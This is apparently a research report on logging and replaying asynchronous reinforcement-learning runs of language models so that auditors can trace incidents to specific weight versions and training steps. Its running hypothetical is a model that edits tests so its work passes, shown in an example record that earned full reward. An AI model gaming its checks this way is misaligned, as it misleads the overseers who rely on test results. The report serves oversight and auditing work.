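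Each request counts tokens from zero, so the developer has to adjust the positions when an interruption splits a rollout across requests. Suppose the engine aborts the example rollout after 9,000 tokens and the agent resubmits the partial answer as part of a new prompt. The aborted request returns a span from 0 to 9,000, and the new request returns 0 to 8,000 for "119" and 8,000 to 15,000 for "120". The developer has to add 9,000 to every position in the second list before joining the two. Otherwise, the plan at tokens 8,400 to 8,500 would appear to come from both version 118 and version 120, and the edit would lie outside every span. An agent that calls tools usually sends a new request at each turn, so a long task can require this adjustment dozens of times.

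vLLM's example script *RLHF Async New APIs* shows one way to test the labels. It starts 13 prompts on a small base model, pauses when any answer reaches ten tokens, loads the post-trained version of the same model and labels it "v2". Afterwards it starts a fresh engine with the post-trained weights, gives it each prompt and the tokens from before the swap, and compares the continuations token by token. On Nvidia GPUs, with settings that make the output deterministic, all 13 continuations must match exactly. This tests the pause-and-swap mechanism well because a whole round of post-training separates the two models, but it would be a weak test of whether a token came from version 118 or 119, since neighbouring versions may well write the same hundred tokens.

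A stricter design ties each label to a particular set of weights. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) describes a system from the cloud company Modal in which the trainer publishes every version as an immutable file. Each request lists the acceptable versions, a small program in front of the engine rejects the request if the engine can't reach one of them, and the response includes the version actually used. vLLM users could get part of this benefit by putting a checksum of the weights in the label.

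Spans don't reveal stale caches, so the record should also say whether the engine cleared its KV cache at each update.

Some systems keep coarser labels, such as the single version number per trajectory in *Motif 3*. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese language model, describes keeping a list of all the versions that generated each response. In the example, that list would be 118, 119, 120. This is enough for the developers to discard a response whose oldest version is too far behind the trainer, but it doesn't show which version made the edit. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the finest labels, a version number for every token. In the example, spans record the same information in nine values instead of 24,000.

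### Exact tokens

A language model outputs token IDs, numbers that stand for entries in its vocabulary. Most software for agents exchanges text instead, so a trainer that receives only the text has to convert it back into tokens. The result may differ from what the model sampled. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* names this problem and gives three causes:

- **Several tokenizations of the same text.** A model may write "HAVING" as H + AVING, while the tokenizer later splits it into HAV + ING.
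- **Rewritten tool calls.** A parser turns the model's tool call into a data object, and other code turns it back into text with different spacing. Some parsers also repair invalid JSON, the usual format for these calls.
- **Different chat templates.** Two programs may wrap the same messages in different markers.

A text log without the sampled token IDs can mislead an auditor. Suppose the model sampled HAVING as H and then AVING, with probabilities 0.02 and 0.9, or 0.018 for the pair. Retokenizing the text might instead produce HAV and then ING, which the model would have given probabilities of 0.001 and 0.95, or 0.00095 for the pair. An auditor who recomputes probabilities from the text would then get a figure 19 times too low and may suspect that the version label is wrong. If the new split has one token more or fewer, every later position in the version spans is also off by one. If a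 parser repaired a tool call, the text log shows the repaired command instead of the one the model wrote.

The record needs the exact token IDs of both the prompt and the answer, which vLLM can return along with the text since version 0.10.2. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that some trainers repair drift by inserting the originally sampled tokens into the next prompt, so they evaluate the next answer under a prompt the model never received. The server in *Miles v0.1* avoids this mismatch by storing the prompt and output IDs after each successful completion and overriding any token data the agent software supplies. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline that carries the IDs unchanged from generation to training.

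Some tokens in a long agent task may still have no exact original. *T1* (2026) classifies each position in its training data as exactly aligned, re-tokenized or placeholder. An auditor could use the same classification to decide which parts of a rollout are safe to rescore.

### The probabilities at the time

The record should also include the log-probability the engine assigned to each token when sampling it. Many trainers already store these values for importance sampling correction, and the training framework in *MOLT* (2026) and the system in *TeleChat to Xing4* keep the original values after the weights change. An auditor can use them to check a version label by rescoring the tokens under that version. If the label is right, the new values should nearly match the recorded ones, apart from numerical differences between the engine and the trainer.

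A token's stored probability is ambiguous without the sampling settings. Many engines sample each token from a nucleus, the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9, and scale up the probabilities in that set so they total 1. A token with probability 0.18 in the full distribution then has probability 0.20 in a nucleus that holds 0.9. The Beam developers therefore record the nucleus used at every step, and their trainer applies the same one.

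Beam and Miles also record which experts the model used. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones. This field can be large. Motif 3's model has 51 such layers and uses eight experts in each, so recording the choices for one token takes 408 numbers, or 816 bytes at two bytes each. The token's ID and log-probability together take about eight bytes.

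### Settings, tools and rewards

Temperature, random seed, length limits, number format and engine version show how the engine chose tokens from the model's probabilities. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends attaching a file with such details to every checkpoint. His file lists the model revision, library versions, algorithm, dataset, seeds, and checksums of the tokenizer and chat template.

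Verma learned the value of recording a run's settings when he failed to reproduce a result. His runs used a method for faster generation in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. The acceptance rate was about 0.283 in his first run and about 0.0005 on a later software version. He could not fully recover the first run's settings, so he couldn't establish whether the new software caused the drop.

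The record must contain tool results because they show what the model was reacting to. If the test runner printed "permission denied" before the model edited the tests, the edit may have been a workaround for a broken environment. Verma's log keeps only a digest of each tool response to save space, which is enough for some checks but doesn't let an auditor replay the exchange. The record also needs the environment's version, such as a checksum of the container image and the code repository's commit, because a developer may fix a faulty test during a run.

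The total reward shows how strongly training favoured a rollout, but its components are needed to see why. One of Verma's runs trained an agent to answer questions by searching. Its reward was a weighted sum of terms for correctness, use of sources, cost and avoiding repeated searches. The auxiliary terms improved and the total gave no sign of a problem, while the share of exactly correct answers fell. Only the separate terms showed that the agent was gaining reward from the easier ones.

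Verma also records a version number for the reward code and another for the parser. In verl, a widely used training library, the reward function often receives only the answer text and the correct solution, so his code has to extract the tool calls from the transcript. A new parser can change a rollout's reward even when the model's output is the same. An auditor who has the version numbers and the original output can run the old and new code on the same rollout. The same applies to a judge model's instructions, which the Beam developers revised during their run.

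### From rollout to gradient

To find out what the model learned from an incident, the auditor has to know which optimizer step used the rollout. Motif 3's system records the step for which each trajectory is eligible, but an eligible trajectory can still be discarded, so the record must also show which step, if any, used it.

*RoboLineage* (2026) offers a model for this kind of record. It describes a system for training robots that keeps a graph linking each attempt by the robot to the review that accepted or rejected it, the dataset it entered, the policy trained on that dataset and the evaluation that followed. The software freezes the dataset in a "dataset lock" before training starts and ties every policy to one lock. An operator can trace a policy back to the attempts behind it.

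Asynchronous reinforcement learning has no single dataset to freeze. In the system *FlashREINFORCE* describes, the trainer builds each batch from whichever rollouts finish next. The nearest equivalent to a frozen dataset would be a list of the rollout identifiers used in each optimizer step. If step 123 used a rollout with edited tests, version 123 and all later versions were trained partly on it.

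A rollout on the list may not have changed the weights. Its advantage may have been zero, clipping may have removed many of its tokens, or the trainer may have left it out of the loss for being too long, as Motif 3's trainer does. The record should therefore include the advantage and the number of tokens that contributed to the gradient. It should also identify the other rollouts in the group, since an auditor needs their rewards to recompute the advantage. Some trainers use a rollout more than once, so the record has to allow several steps per rollout.

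Restarts can make version numbers ambiguous. If a run crashes at step 130 and resumes from a checkpoint at step 100, it may produce a second version 120 from different rollouts. The record therefore needs both the version number and the restart number to identify the weights. *TeleChat to Xing4* describes recording the state of the training data before saving the model and optimizer, which helps keep the data state consistent with the saved model and optimizer after a crash.

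### Rollouts that never reached the trainer

Developers may discard a rollout because it is too old or too long, because the batch is already full, or because it was cut off when the engine aborted its requests. Discarded rollouts are still evidence for an auditor, because the model produced that behaviour even if no later version learned from it.

Leaving discarded rollouts out of the record can bias any estimate of how often the model misbehaves. In the Beam run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. Slow rollouts are the most likely to exceed a time or staleness limit, and a model that has failed for an hour may be more likely to edit the tests. Suppose a run produces 10,000 rollouts and discards 500. If the model edits the tests in 1% of the rollouts that are kept and 20% of those that are discarded, the true rate is 1.95%, nearly twice the rate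 in the training data.

When a failure is blamed on the environment, the record must contain more than that label. GLM-5's developers record a reason for each failed sample and exclude those in which the environment collapsed. Excluding them makes sense for training, since a crashed container is weak evidence of an answer's quality. But a model can crash its own container, for instance by deleting files or starting too many processes. If the developer keeps only the label "environment failure", an auditor can't tell a hardware fault from something the model did.

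The record of a discarded rollout should contain everything generated before it was discarded, the reason for discarding it, and the program or person that decided it. vLLM already returns version spans for the partial output of an aborted request, so the developer only has to save them. *RoboLineage* keeps rejected attempts linked to the rest of its graph for audit and failure analysis. In a test on 500 robot attempts, the full system admitted to the training data about four (2.1%) of the 194 that human experts had rejected. An auditor could not find such errors if the system kept only the attempts it accepted.

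Attempts made before training belong in the archive too. Motif 3's developers ran each candidate task four to eight times with the starting model to remove tasks that were too easy or too hard. Those attempts show how often the model misbehaved before reinforcement learning began.

### How much developers log

Published accounts describe what systems record for training, but rarely how long developers keep it. In *Polar* (2026), the trace sent to the trainer contains the prompt, the sampled tokens, optional log-probabilities, a mask that marks the policy's own tokens, the rewards and the provenance. These fields cover many of an auditor's needs if the developer archives the traces.

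Verma's advice is more explicit. He writes one line of structured text per rollout, with the full transcript, tool calls, reward components and error flags. He recommends logging everything during evaluations, and only a sample during training if the volume is too high. His experience comes from runs on one or a few GPUs, so it doesn't show what large developers do.

Random sampling works for common behaviour but is unreliable for rare incidents. If the model edits the tests in 20 rollouts and the developer keeps a random 5% of all rollouts, there is a 36% chance that the sample will contain none of those 20. There is also almost no chance of keeping all eight rollouts for a given prompt, so an auditor could rarely recompute an advantage. A developer who has to sample should keep or drop whole groups, and keep every rollout that a monitor flags.

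Storage space is a weak reason to leave out tokens and their log-probabilities. A run with 2,000 optimizer steps and 512 rollouts of 24,000 tokens per step produces about 25 billion tokens. Storing each token's ID and log-probability in a total of eight bytes would take roughly 200 GB. Recording expert choices at Motif 3's 816 bytes per token would add about 20 TB, and large tool results or copies of the environment could add much more. If space is short, the developer can save those larger fields for only a sample of rollouts and still keep the tokens of every rollout.

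### Keeping the weights

The weights take far more space. Jiang puts one checkpoint of a very large model at roughly 500 GB, so 2,000 versions would take 1 PB. Verma reports that saving hundreds of gigabytes to network storage can take more than 20 minutes, and he advises keeping few checkpoints. Most version labels would then refer to weights that no longer exist.

Storing only the differences between versions makes a complete archive much smaller, because few weights change at each step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) compared consecutive versions of models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights over 400 training steps. On average, about 99% of the weights were bit-for-bit identical, and the share stayed above 98% at every step.

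Each training step changes nearly every weight in the trainer's 32-bit master copy, but because of rounding, it changes few weights in the 16-bit copy that the model runs on. That copy uses the BF16 format, which has only two or three significant digits, so a weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its rounded value changes. For a weight of 0.05, that is about 0.0002. At the learning rate in these experiments, Adam, the usual optimizer, typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the change would take around 65 steps in the same direction.

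*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in larger models. In a model with 30 billion weights, 0.6% to 0.7% of the 16-bit values changed per step under five kinds of training, including asynchronous and agent training. At least 98% stayed the same in all four models tested, the largest with 671 billion weights.

A stored difference has to contain the position of each changed weight as well as its new value. Hu and colleagues use two bytes for the value and four for the position, and estimate that compression can reduce the total to 3.2 bytes. For a model with 250 billion 16-bit weights, which also takes 500 GB, the archive would come to:

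| What the developer stores | Per version | 2,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 500 GB | 1,000 TB |
| New values only, 1% changed | 5 GB | 10 TB |
| New values and positions, 1% changed | 15 GB | 30 TB |
| The same, compressed | 8 GB | 16 TB |
| Compressed, 0.6% changed | 4.8 GB | 9.6 TB |

To restore version 1,777, the developer would start from a full copy and apply each difference in turn. Miahi and Belilovsky's method stores the new values rather than amounts to add, so rounding errors can't build up and the result is exact. In their live training runs, the average difference for a 7-billion-weight model took 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for a full copy, and every transfer passed a checksum test. One damaged file would still corrupt all later versions up to the next full copy. Saving a full copy every 100 versions would add 10 TB to the archive in the table, and restoring any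 version would then take at most 99 differences.

Some developers may already have these files. Hu and colleagues cite the coding company Cursor, whose inference clusters rebuild each version from a shared chain of differences in cloud storage. A developer who sends weights this way only needs to keep the files. The archive can skip versions the trainer never sent to the engine, since no rollout came from them.

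The savings depend on the training method and the number format. The rounding explanation applies to the Adam optimizer at the small learning rates typical of reinforcement learning. Jiang notes that nobody has established whether it also holds for Muon, a newer optimizer that Motif 3's developers used in a later training stage. Jiang's 500 GB figure is for weights of about four bits each, so recording a weight's position in four bytes would take about eight times the space of the weight itself. Fewer weights may change in such a coarse format, but the archive must also preserve the scaling factors that groups of weights share.

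The differences also cover only the weights that the engine runs. They let an auditor rescore or resample a rollout, but to repeat the training, the developer would need the 32-bit master copy of the weights and the optimizer's internal state. Storing differences would save almost no space for the master copy, because more than 99% of its weights changed at each step in Hu and colleagues' measurements.

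### An example record

The hypothetical rollout with the edited tests could have the record below, in which all values are invented. Positions count only the model's own tokens, after the developer has joined the spans from separate requests. The trainer was at version 122 when it used the rollout, so the rollout contributed to step 123.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Run 7, no restarts; group 15,610; rollout 5 of 8 | Which attempt was this, and which others did the trainer compare it with? |
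| Version spans | 0–9,000: version 118, checksum 3f9a; 9,000–17,000: version 119, checksum c204; 17,000–24,000: version 120, checksum 71be | Which weights sampled each token? |
| KV cache | Cleared at both updates | Did older weights affect later tokens? |
| Tokens | Prompt and output IDs for 31 model calls | What exactly did the model read and write? |
| Probabilities | Log-probability, nucleus and experts for each token | How likely was each choice at the time? |
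| Settings | Temperature 1.0; nucleus threshold 0.95; seed 5521; engine build 4c1d; 8-bit weights | How did the engine choose among the tokens? |
| Tool results | Full text of 30 results | What was the model reacting to? |
| Environment | Container image b72e; repository commit 90fa | What could the model see and change? |
| Reward | Total 1.0: tests passed 1.0, format penalty 0 | What earned the reward? |
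| Reward code | Reward version 14; parser version 6 | Would today's code give the same score? |
| Outcome | Finished normally; accepted by the staleness filter | Did the rollout reach the trainer, and if not, why? |
| Use in training | Optimizer step 123; advantage 2.47; 23,690 of 24,000 tokens contributed to the gradient | Which versions learned from it, and how strongly? |

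## What can be reproduced, and at what cost

An auditor with a full record and the saved weights can reproduce an incident in three ways. Rescoring recomputes the probabilities of the logged tokens, resampling generates new text from the saved weights, and rerunning repeats the training.

### Rescore, resample or rerun

Rescoring takes the least GPU time, because the model doesn't have to generate anything. The auditor feeds the logged tokens through a saved version, and the GPU processes thousands of positions in parallel. Rescoring the hypothetical 24,000-token rollout in which the model edited the tests would take about 1.5 quadrillion operations for a model with 32 billion weights, or a few seconds on one H100. Rescoring checks the version label, and it would also usually expose a sentence that someone inserted into the log later.

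An auditor can resample with fresh random numbers to see how often a version edits the tests from a given starting point. The auditor can also reuse the original random seed to try to regenerate the incident token for token. An exact match would confirm that the recorded weights, prompt and settings were enough to produce the incident.

A rerun starts from a saved training state and trains the later versions again. It is the only one of the three that can test whether something in training caused a behavior. For example, the auditor could repeat steps 101 to 123 with a corrected reward and see whether version 123 still edits tests. If a rerun with the original reward reproduces the original run exactly, any difference in the rerun with the corrected reward comes from the reward. Otherwise the auditor needs several runs with each reward to separate its effect from chance.

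The table gives costs for generation on H100s at 1,200 tokens a second, with 512 rollouts of 24,000 tokens per training step.

| | Needs | Cost in the example | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore | Exact tokens, weights, sampling settings | Seconds for one rollout | How often the behaviour would recur |
| Resample | The same, plus the files and tools as they stood | 67 minutes for 200 rollouts | Why the version has this tendency |
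| Rerun | Full training state, data, reward code, tools | 65 GPU-hours to generate 23 steps; 5,700 for 2,000 steps | Whether one rerun is typical, unless it is exact |

### Why the same weights can give different text

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. If the two 4s are added first, the sum is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results, although the true sum is zero.

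A language model computes each of its internal values by adding thousands of products. The GPU does this with kernels, small programs that divide an operation among its cores. When the engine is serving many requests, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. When there are few requests, the kernel keeps the cores busy by splitting each sum into parts and adding the partial results. Splitting a sum changes how it is rounded, so the rounding depends on how many other requests the engine is serving.

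The kernels used for text generation almost never add results in the order in which GPU cores finish, according to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The lab therefore argues that unpredictable finishing order, which engineers often blame, doesn't explain why the same prompt can produce different answers. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got the same bits every time. They then sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights. They got 80 different answers, even at temperature 0, where the engine always chooses the most probable token. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

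Rounding can change which token a model chooses only when two tokens are nearly tied, but long answers contain many near-ties. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. They tested four models on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, with the models always choosing the most probable token. Each model ran in 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

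The largest effect was on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model tested on the 2024 AIME. In the usual 16-bit format, BF16, the standard deviation across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,200 tokens for the length of its answer to a given problem. The contest has only 30 problems, so the spread in accuracy is about what 30 coin flips would give. Changing the hardware or the batch size had roughly the same effect as sampling new answers.

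Calculating in FP32, a 32-bit format, almost removed the problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's answers diverged on over 90% of the problems in BF16, a 16-bit format, but only 2.2% in FP32. However, FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues also propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

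Rounding is a much bigger problem for exact resampling than for rescoring. If it changes one token in 10,000 on average, a rollout of 24,000 tokens has a 9% chance of coming out the same, and everything after the first changed token may be different. When rescoring, the auditor feeds the model the logged tokens regardless of what it would have sampled, so small errors stay small. An auditor who needs only a close match can therefore rescore on different hardware.

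### Kernels that give the same result in any batch

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. For attention, the step in which a model looks back at earlier tokens, Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of each part of the sum instead of the number of parts. A cache of 1,000 tokens always splits into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on an 8-billion-weight model, the kernels increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

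The slowdown can affect requests that don't need exact results. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required determinism forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes generating tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, checking them with a fixed order of addition, and going back to the first mismatch, if any. This suits a service where only a few requests need exact results, but an auditor who doesn't yet know which rollout will matter would want all of them to be exact.

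Deterministic inference has since become much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the engine switches between kernels as its load changes. Their software finds the few values that control this choice and fixes them before the engine starts. The time per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times that of the unmodified engine, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang.

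They also tested exact resampling at a temperature of 1, where the engine chooses tokens at random. On each of three models, the largest with 70 billion weights, they generated 512 seeded rollouts and replayed them alongside different requests. Every token matched, and so did every probability when they rescored the rollouts. Throughput was 8% to 16% lower than normal. In the same tests, SGLang's deterministic mode reproduced rollouts only when every request in the batch sampled in the same way, and its seeded rollouts changed whenever another request used temperature 0 or nucleus sampling. An auditor should therefore test a deterministic mode under mixed loads before relying on it.

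These guarantees apply to one deployment, because an engine running on a different number of GPUs may divide each layer differently and so add the partial sums in another order, which can change the result. The kernels in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) combine partial sums in a fixed tree, so the result stays the same when the number of GPUs sharing a layer changes. This would help an auditor who has fewer GPUs than the developer.

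Another approach is to record the batches without changing the kernels. *ScaleRLT* (2026) tests this on looped transformers, models that pass text through the same layers several times. The system records which requests shared a batch, the order of the steps and the kernel in use, then recomputes the probabilities under the same conditions. The recomputed probabilities matched the originals bit for bit in all 167 test cases, including 36 in which the batch shrank as answers finished. The tests used only eight prompts at a time. For a large run, the auditor would have to rebuild the whole batch that contained the rollout being audited.

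### Exact repetition of a training run

Training has a source of randomness that generation lacks, because some standard kernels for computing gradients add results in whatever order the cores finish. The explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects for generation is therefore correct for training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a Chinese language model, removes this randomness by giving each group of cores its own storage and adding the contents in a fixed order at the end. It uses deterministic, batch-invariant kernels from pre-training through to inference, and its developers report little loss of speed.

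LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes two separate reinforcement learning runs that produced identical curves. Both used SGLang to generate rollouts and the Slime library to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with GRPO. Reproducing the run exactly required batch-invariant kernels, a seed for every request, an older attention kernel for the gradients, and a fixed method of combining results across GPUs. In a separate test of 256 requests, LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, measured an average slowdown of 34.35% for generation alone. The slowdown for the whole training loop could be higher or lower. At the time, the method didn't support mixture-of-experts models or layers split over more than two GPUs.

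A demonstration in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* aimed instead to make the trainer and the engine agree within a single run. The engineers matched every kernel in vLLM with its counterpart in TorchTitan, a training library, and trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on school mathematics. The two programs gave every token exactly the same probability, so an auditor could test the log by rescoring it with the trainer, without allowing for numerical error. The run was 2.4 times slower than an ordinary one. It alternated between generation and training on one machine, which the engineers note is uncommon at large scale.

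Developers have their own reason to want this agreement, since training can fail without it. Xin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with a recipe known to be unstable in BF16. With the ordinary kernels, its average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With their kernels in both the engine and the trainer, reward reached 0.843 by step 600, at 1.18 times the cost per token. A developer who uses these kernels for stability also gets exact rescoring.

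In verl, exact repetition is a setting. Hu, Huang and colleagues, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, describe five layers that it has to control:

- the mathematical operations in the trainer
- settings that every process inherits, such as how Python orders its data
- the engine's batch invariance and random seeds
- the order in which requests run and the server that handles each
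- the reward model, which has to score one answer at a time

The setting typically reduces throughput by 10% to 30% without a reward model, and by much more with one. Hu and colleagues recommend it for debugging and research but not for production. Their example test compares two runs of only five steps each, using a policy with half a billion weights.

Even with every deterministic setting on, a rerun needs the same software and hardware layout to reproduce the original. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the company's training software, lists the number of GPUs, the division of work among them and the library versions among the things to hold constant. It also reports that the general deterministic settings don't cover the special kernels for DeepSeek-V4. In a test on an eight-layer version of the model, two groups of these kernels gave different results from run to run.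 The configuration that did repeat exactly works only with short texts.

### Tools and their timing

verl's deterministic mode works only for rollouts in which the model answers once. An agent that uses tools sends a new request after every tool result, and the tools take a different time in each run. A test suite that finishes in 3.1 seconds instead of 2.9 may put the agent's next request behind another one. Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can make the order of requests deterministic, and that the problem is inherent in such tasks.

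The tokens may be easier to reproduce than that suggests. If the kernels are batch-invariant, a request gives the same answer whatever its place in the queue. But in verl, each copy of the engine has its own random seed, so a request that goes to another copy gets different random numbers. A developer could instead derive the seed from the rollout and the turn. The single-turn replays by Xin and colleagues make this look feasible, but they have not yet shown it for agent training, which they name as their next target.

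Tool results still have to match. A test log may contain the time of day, a web page may change, and a slow command may time out in one run and finish in the other. The safest method is to give the model the recorded result instead of running the tool again. DeepSeek's sandbox platform can do this because it logs every command with its result. After an interruption, it returns the stored results of finished commands, which also avoids rerunning commands that would do damage if repeated.

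This works only while the model issues the same commands as before. To try a different continuation, the auditor needs the actual files and services. The system in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, restores them from a snapshot or by repeating the earlier actions. It accepts the result only if fingerprints of the restored state match those of the original.

### The update schedule as an input

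No in-flight weight updates are reported for any of these training experiments. Such updates add inputs that no random seed controls, such as the token at which new weights arrive. If the engine generates 50 tokens a second for each rollout, a delay of a tenth of a second moves the switch by five tokens, and a different policy version may then generate a decisive token.

The order in which rollouts finish can also make a run hard to reproduce. The trainer in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) takes completed episodes from a queue without waiting for the slowest. If two rollouts finish almost together when a batch of 512 has one place left, a small network delay can determine which one enters the batch. That slightly changes the next policy version's weights, which in turn changes the rollouts it generates. Deterministic kernels don't prevent this, because they guarantee identical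 results only when the inputs are identical, and here the inputs differ between runs.

The contents of the buffer also depend on timing. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes an asynchronous system in which tasks that finish quickly or fail immediately can enter training more often than slow ones. The effect was small in two runs that the developers checked, with each task's number of training steps staying within two of the median. But two runs can use every task equally often and still train on different rollouts in a different order.

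The best direct evidence that timing changes what a model learns comes from an Atari game. *Cleanba* (Huang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of IMPALA, an earlier design for asynchronous reinforcement learning, that were identical except that the learner in one paused for a second after each update. The policy changed 12 or 13 times during a 240-step trajectory without the pause and once with it. The learning curves, each based on ten random seeds, were noticeably different. *Cleanba* used settings chosen to magnify the effect and tested only one game, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how large it is for language models.

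They fix the lag by always training the learner on data from the second-latest policy. Data generation and training each wait if the other falls behind, so a slow machine delays the run without changing its data. *High-Throughput Synchronous Deep RL* (Liu, Yeh and Schwing, 2020) had already used a fixed lag of one update to make simultaneous generation and training fully deterministic. Its system ran two to six times as fast as synchronous systems.

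A fixed lag is harder to accept for language models that act as agents, because the trainer must again wait for the slowest rollout. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a run in which about one training step in five used at least one rollout that had taken over six hours. Designs such as DORA and Laminar avoid the wait and finish each rollout under one policy version, but rollouts still reach the trainer in an unpredictable order.

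### Recording and replaying the schedule

A developer could record the timing of one run, instead of controlling it, and impose the same timing on a second run. Programmers call this record-and-replay and use it to reproduce faults that depend on timing. The design below is an inference from how the training systems work.

For each weight update, the log would record the token position that every unfinished rollout had reached, because clock times would not match the same positions on a machine of a different speed. It would also list the rollouts in each training batch, in order, and record how the trainer divided them among its GPUs. The batch lists would take little space, about 8 MB for 2,000 steps with 512 rollouts per step and eight bytes per identifier.

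The auditor could then replay the trainer and the engine separately. To replay the trainer, the auditor loads the full training state from step 100, feeds in the recorded batches for steps 101 to 123, and compares the result with the archived version 123. An exact match would show that the recorded rollouts account for the change in the weights. This replay doesn't need the engine, because the record already contains the tokens, their original probabilities and the rewards. For the model with 32 billion weights, the replay takes about 38 H100-hours if each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

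The auditor replays the engine by regenerating a rollout with its original seed and tool results, switching policy versions at the recorded positions. With batch-invariant kernels, the auditor can replay rollouts one at a time and in any order, so a random sample would be enough for a spot check. If the replayed tokens match the log, the recorded versions produced that text under those settings.

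Replaying some runs requires extra data. In the training run behind *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the engine kept its old KV cache after every update. A replay would have to rebuild that cache first. The researchers also recorded which experts the engine used.

The largest item to store is the full training state. With the Adam optimizer, it usually takes 12 bytes per weight, or 384 GB for this model. Saving it every 100 steps would take 7.7 TB over 2,000 steps. If the auditor wants to generate new rollouts from a saved step, for example to rerun training with a corrected reward, the saved state must also include the rollouts that were unfinished at that step, with their files and tools.

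As of December 2026, no published system appears to have replayed a whole training run with in-flight updates. The closest is vLLM's weight-swap test, which uses a fresh engine to regenerate the text produced after a swap. The test uses greedy decoding and involves no training. On AMD GPUs, where batch invariance is incomplete, it requires only a 90% match.

DeepSeek has many of the components, including deterministic kernels and a sandbox log. Its engine also logs each token as soon as the model generates it, so that interrupted rollouts can resume. DeepSeek doesn't describe replaying weight updates or batch order. It does explain that restarting interrupted answers from the beginning would distort training, because short answers are more likely to finish before the next interruption and the model would therefore learn to write shorter ones. An auditor who drops continuations that run out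 of time would bias a resampling test in the same way.

### When matching rates are enough

Many audit questions concern how often a model does something, and for those an exact replay is unnecessary. If the developer's log suggests that version 120 edits the tests in 5% of attempts at a task, the auditor can generate new attempts and compare the rate. The number needed for a margin of error m at 95% confidence is about

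n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

where p is the expected rate. For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is 1,825. At 24,000 tokens each, those rollouts would take one H100 about ten hours.

If the developer's figure comes from 512 rollouts, its margin of error is about 1.9 points either way, so a result of 6.5% from the auditor would not contradict it. If a behaviour never appears in 299 rollouts, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%. All these figures assume independent attempts at the same task. An auditor who wants a rate for a whole set of tasks has to sample many of them, because even a thousand attempts at one task give little information about the others.

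Differences in hardware matter much less for measuring a rate than for an exact replay. Yuan and colleagues also measured accuracy with random sampling, and they recommend averaging several runs and reporting error bars. With 16 answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, the BF16 accuracy of the 7-billion-weight reasoning model had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. They attribute the variation largely to numerical precision, but with 480 answers, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 answers per problem, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 points. An auditor with different GPUs could therefore probably measure the same rate, but a different number format would need its own test.

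When a rollout mixed policy versions, the auditor has to reproduce the mixing too, because the rate may differ from the rate for either version alone. The new attempts should switch weights at positions drawn from the original log.

Comparing rates takes a lot of compute when the question is about training, because each training run counts as a single case even if it produces thousands of rollouts. An auditor who wants to know whether a reward reliably teaches a model to edit tests therefore needs several training runs. Even if the behaviour appears in all three of three reruns, its true rate could be as low as 37% of runs, at 95% confidence.

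An auditor also can't authenticate a particular log by matching rates. A developer could replace an embarrassing rollout with a harmless one from the same version, and the rate in new samples would still look normal. To detect the swap, the auditor would have to replay that rollout with its recorded seed, or replay the training step that used it.

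## Reconstructing an incident from training records

To reconstruct an incident, an investigator has to find out what the model did, when the behaviour first appeared, which policy versions produced it, and whether training reinforced it. Tool calls and their results show what the model did. To date the behaviour, the investigator has to search older rollouts, including those that nobody flagged at the time. To establish which versions produced it and whether training reinforced it, the investigator needs the version labels, advantages and optimizer steps in the provenance record.

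Three developers have published accounts of misbehaviour during training that are detailed enough to check against this list. The accounts all establish fairly well what happened, but none gives the policy version that produced any of the episodes.

### ROME and the firewall alerts

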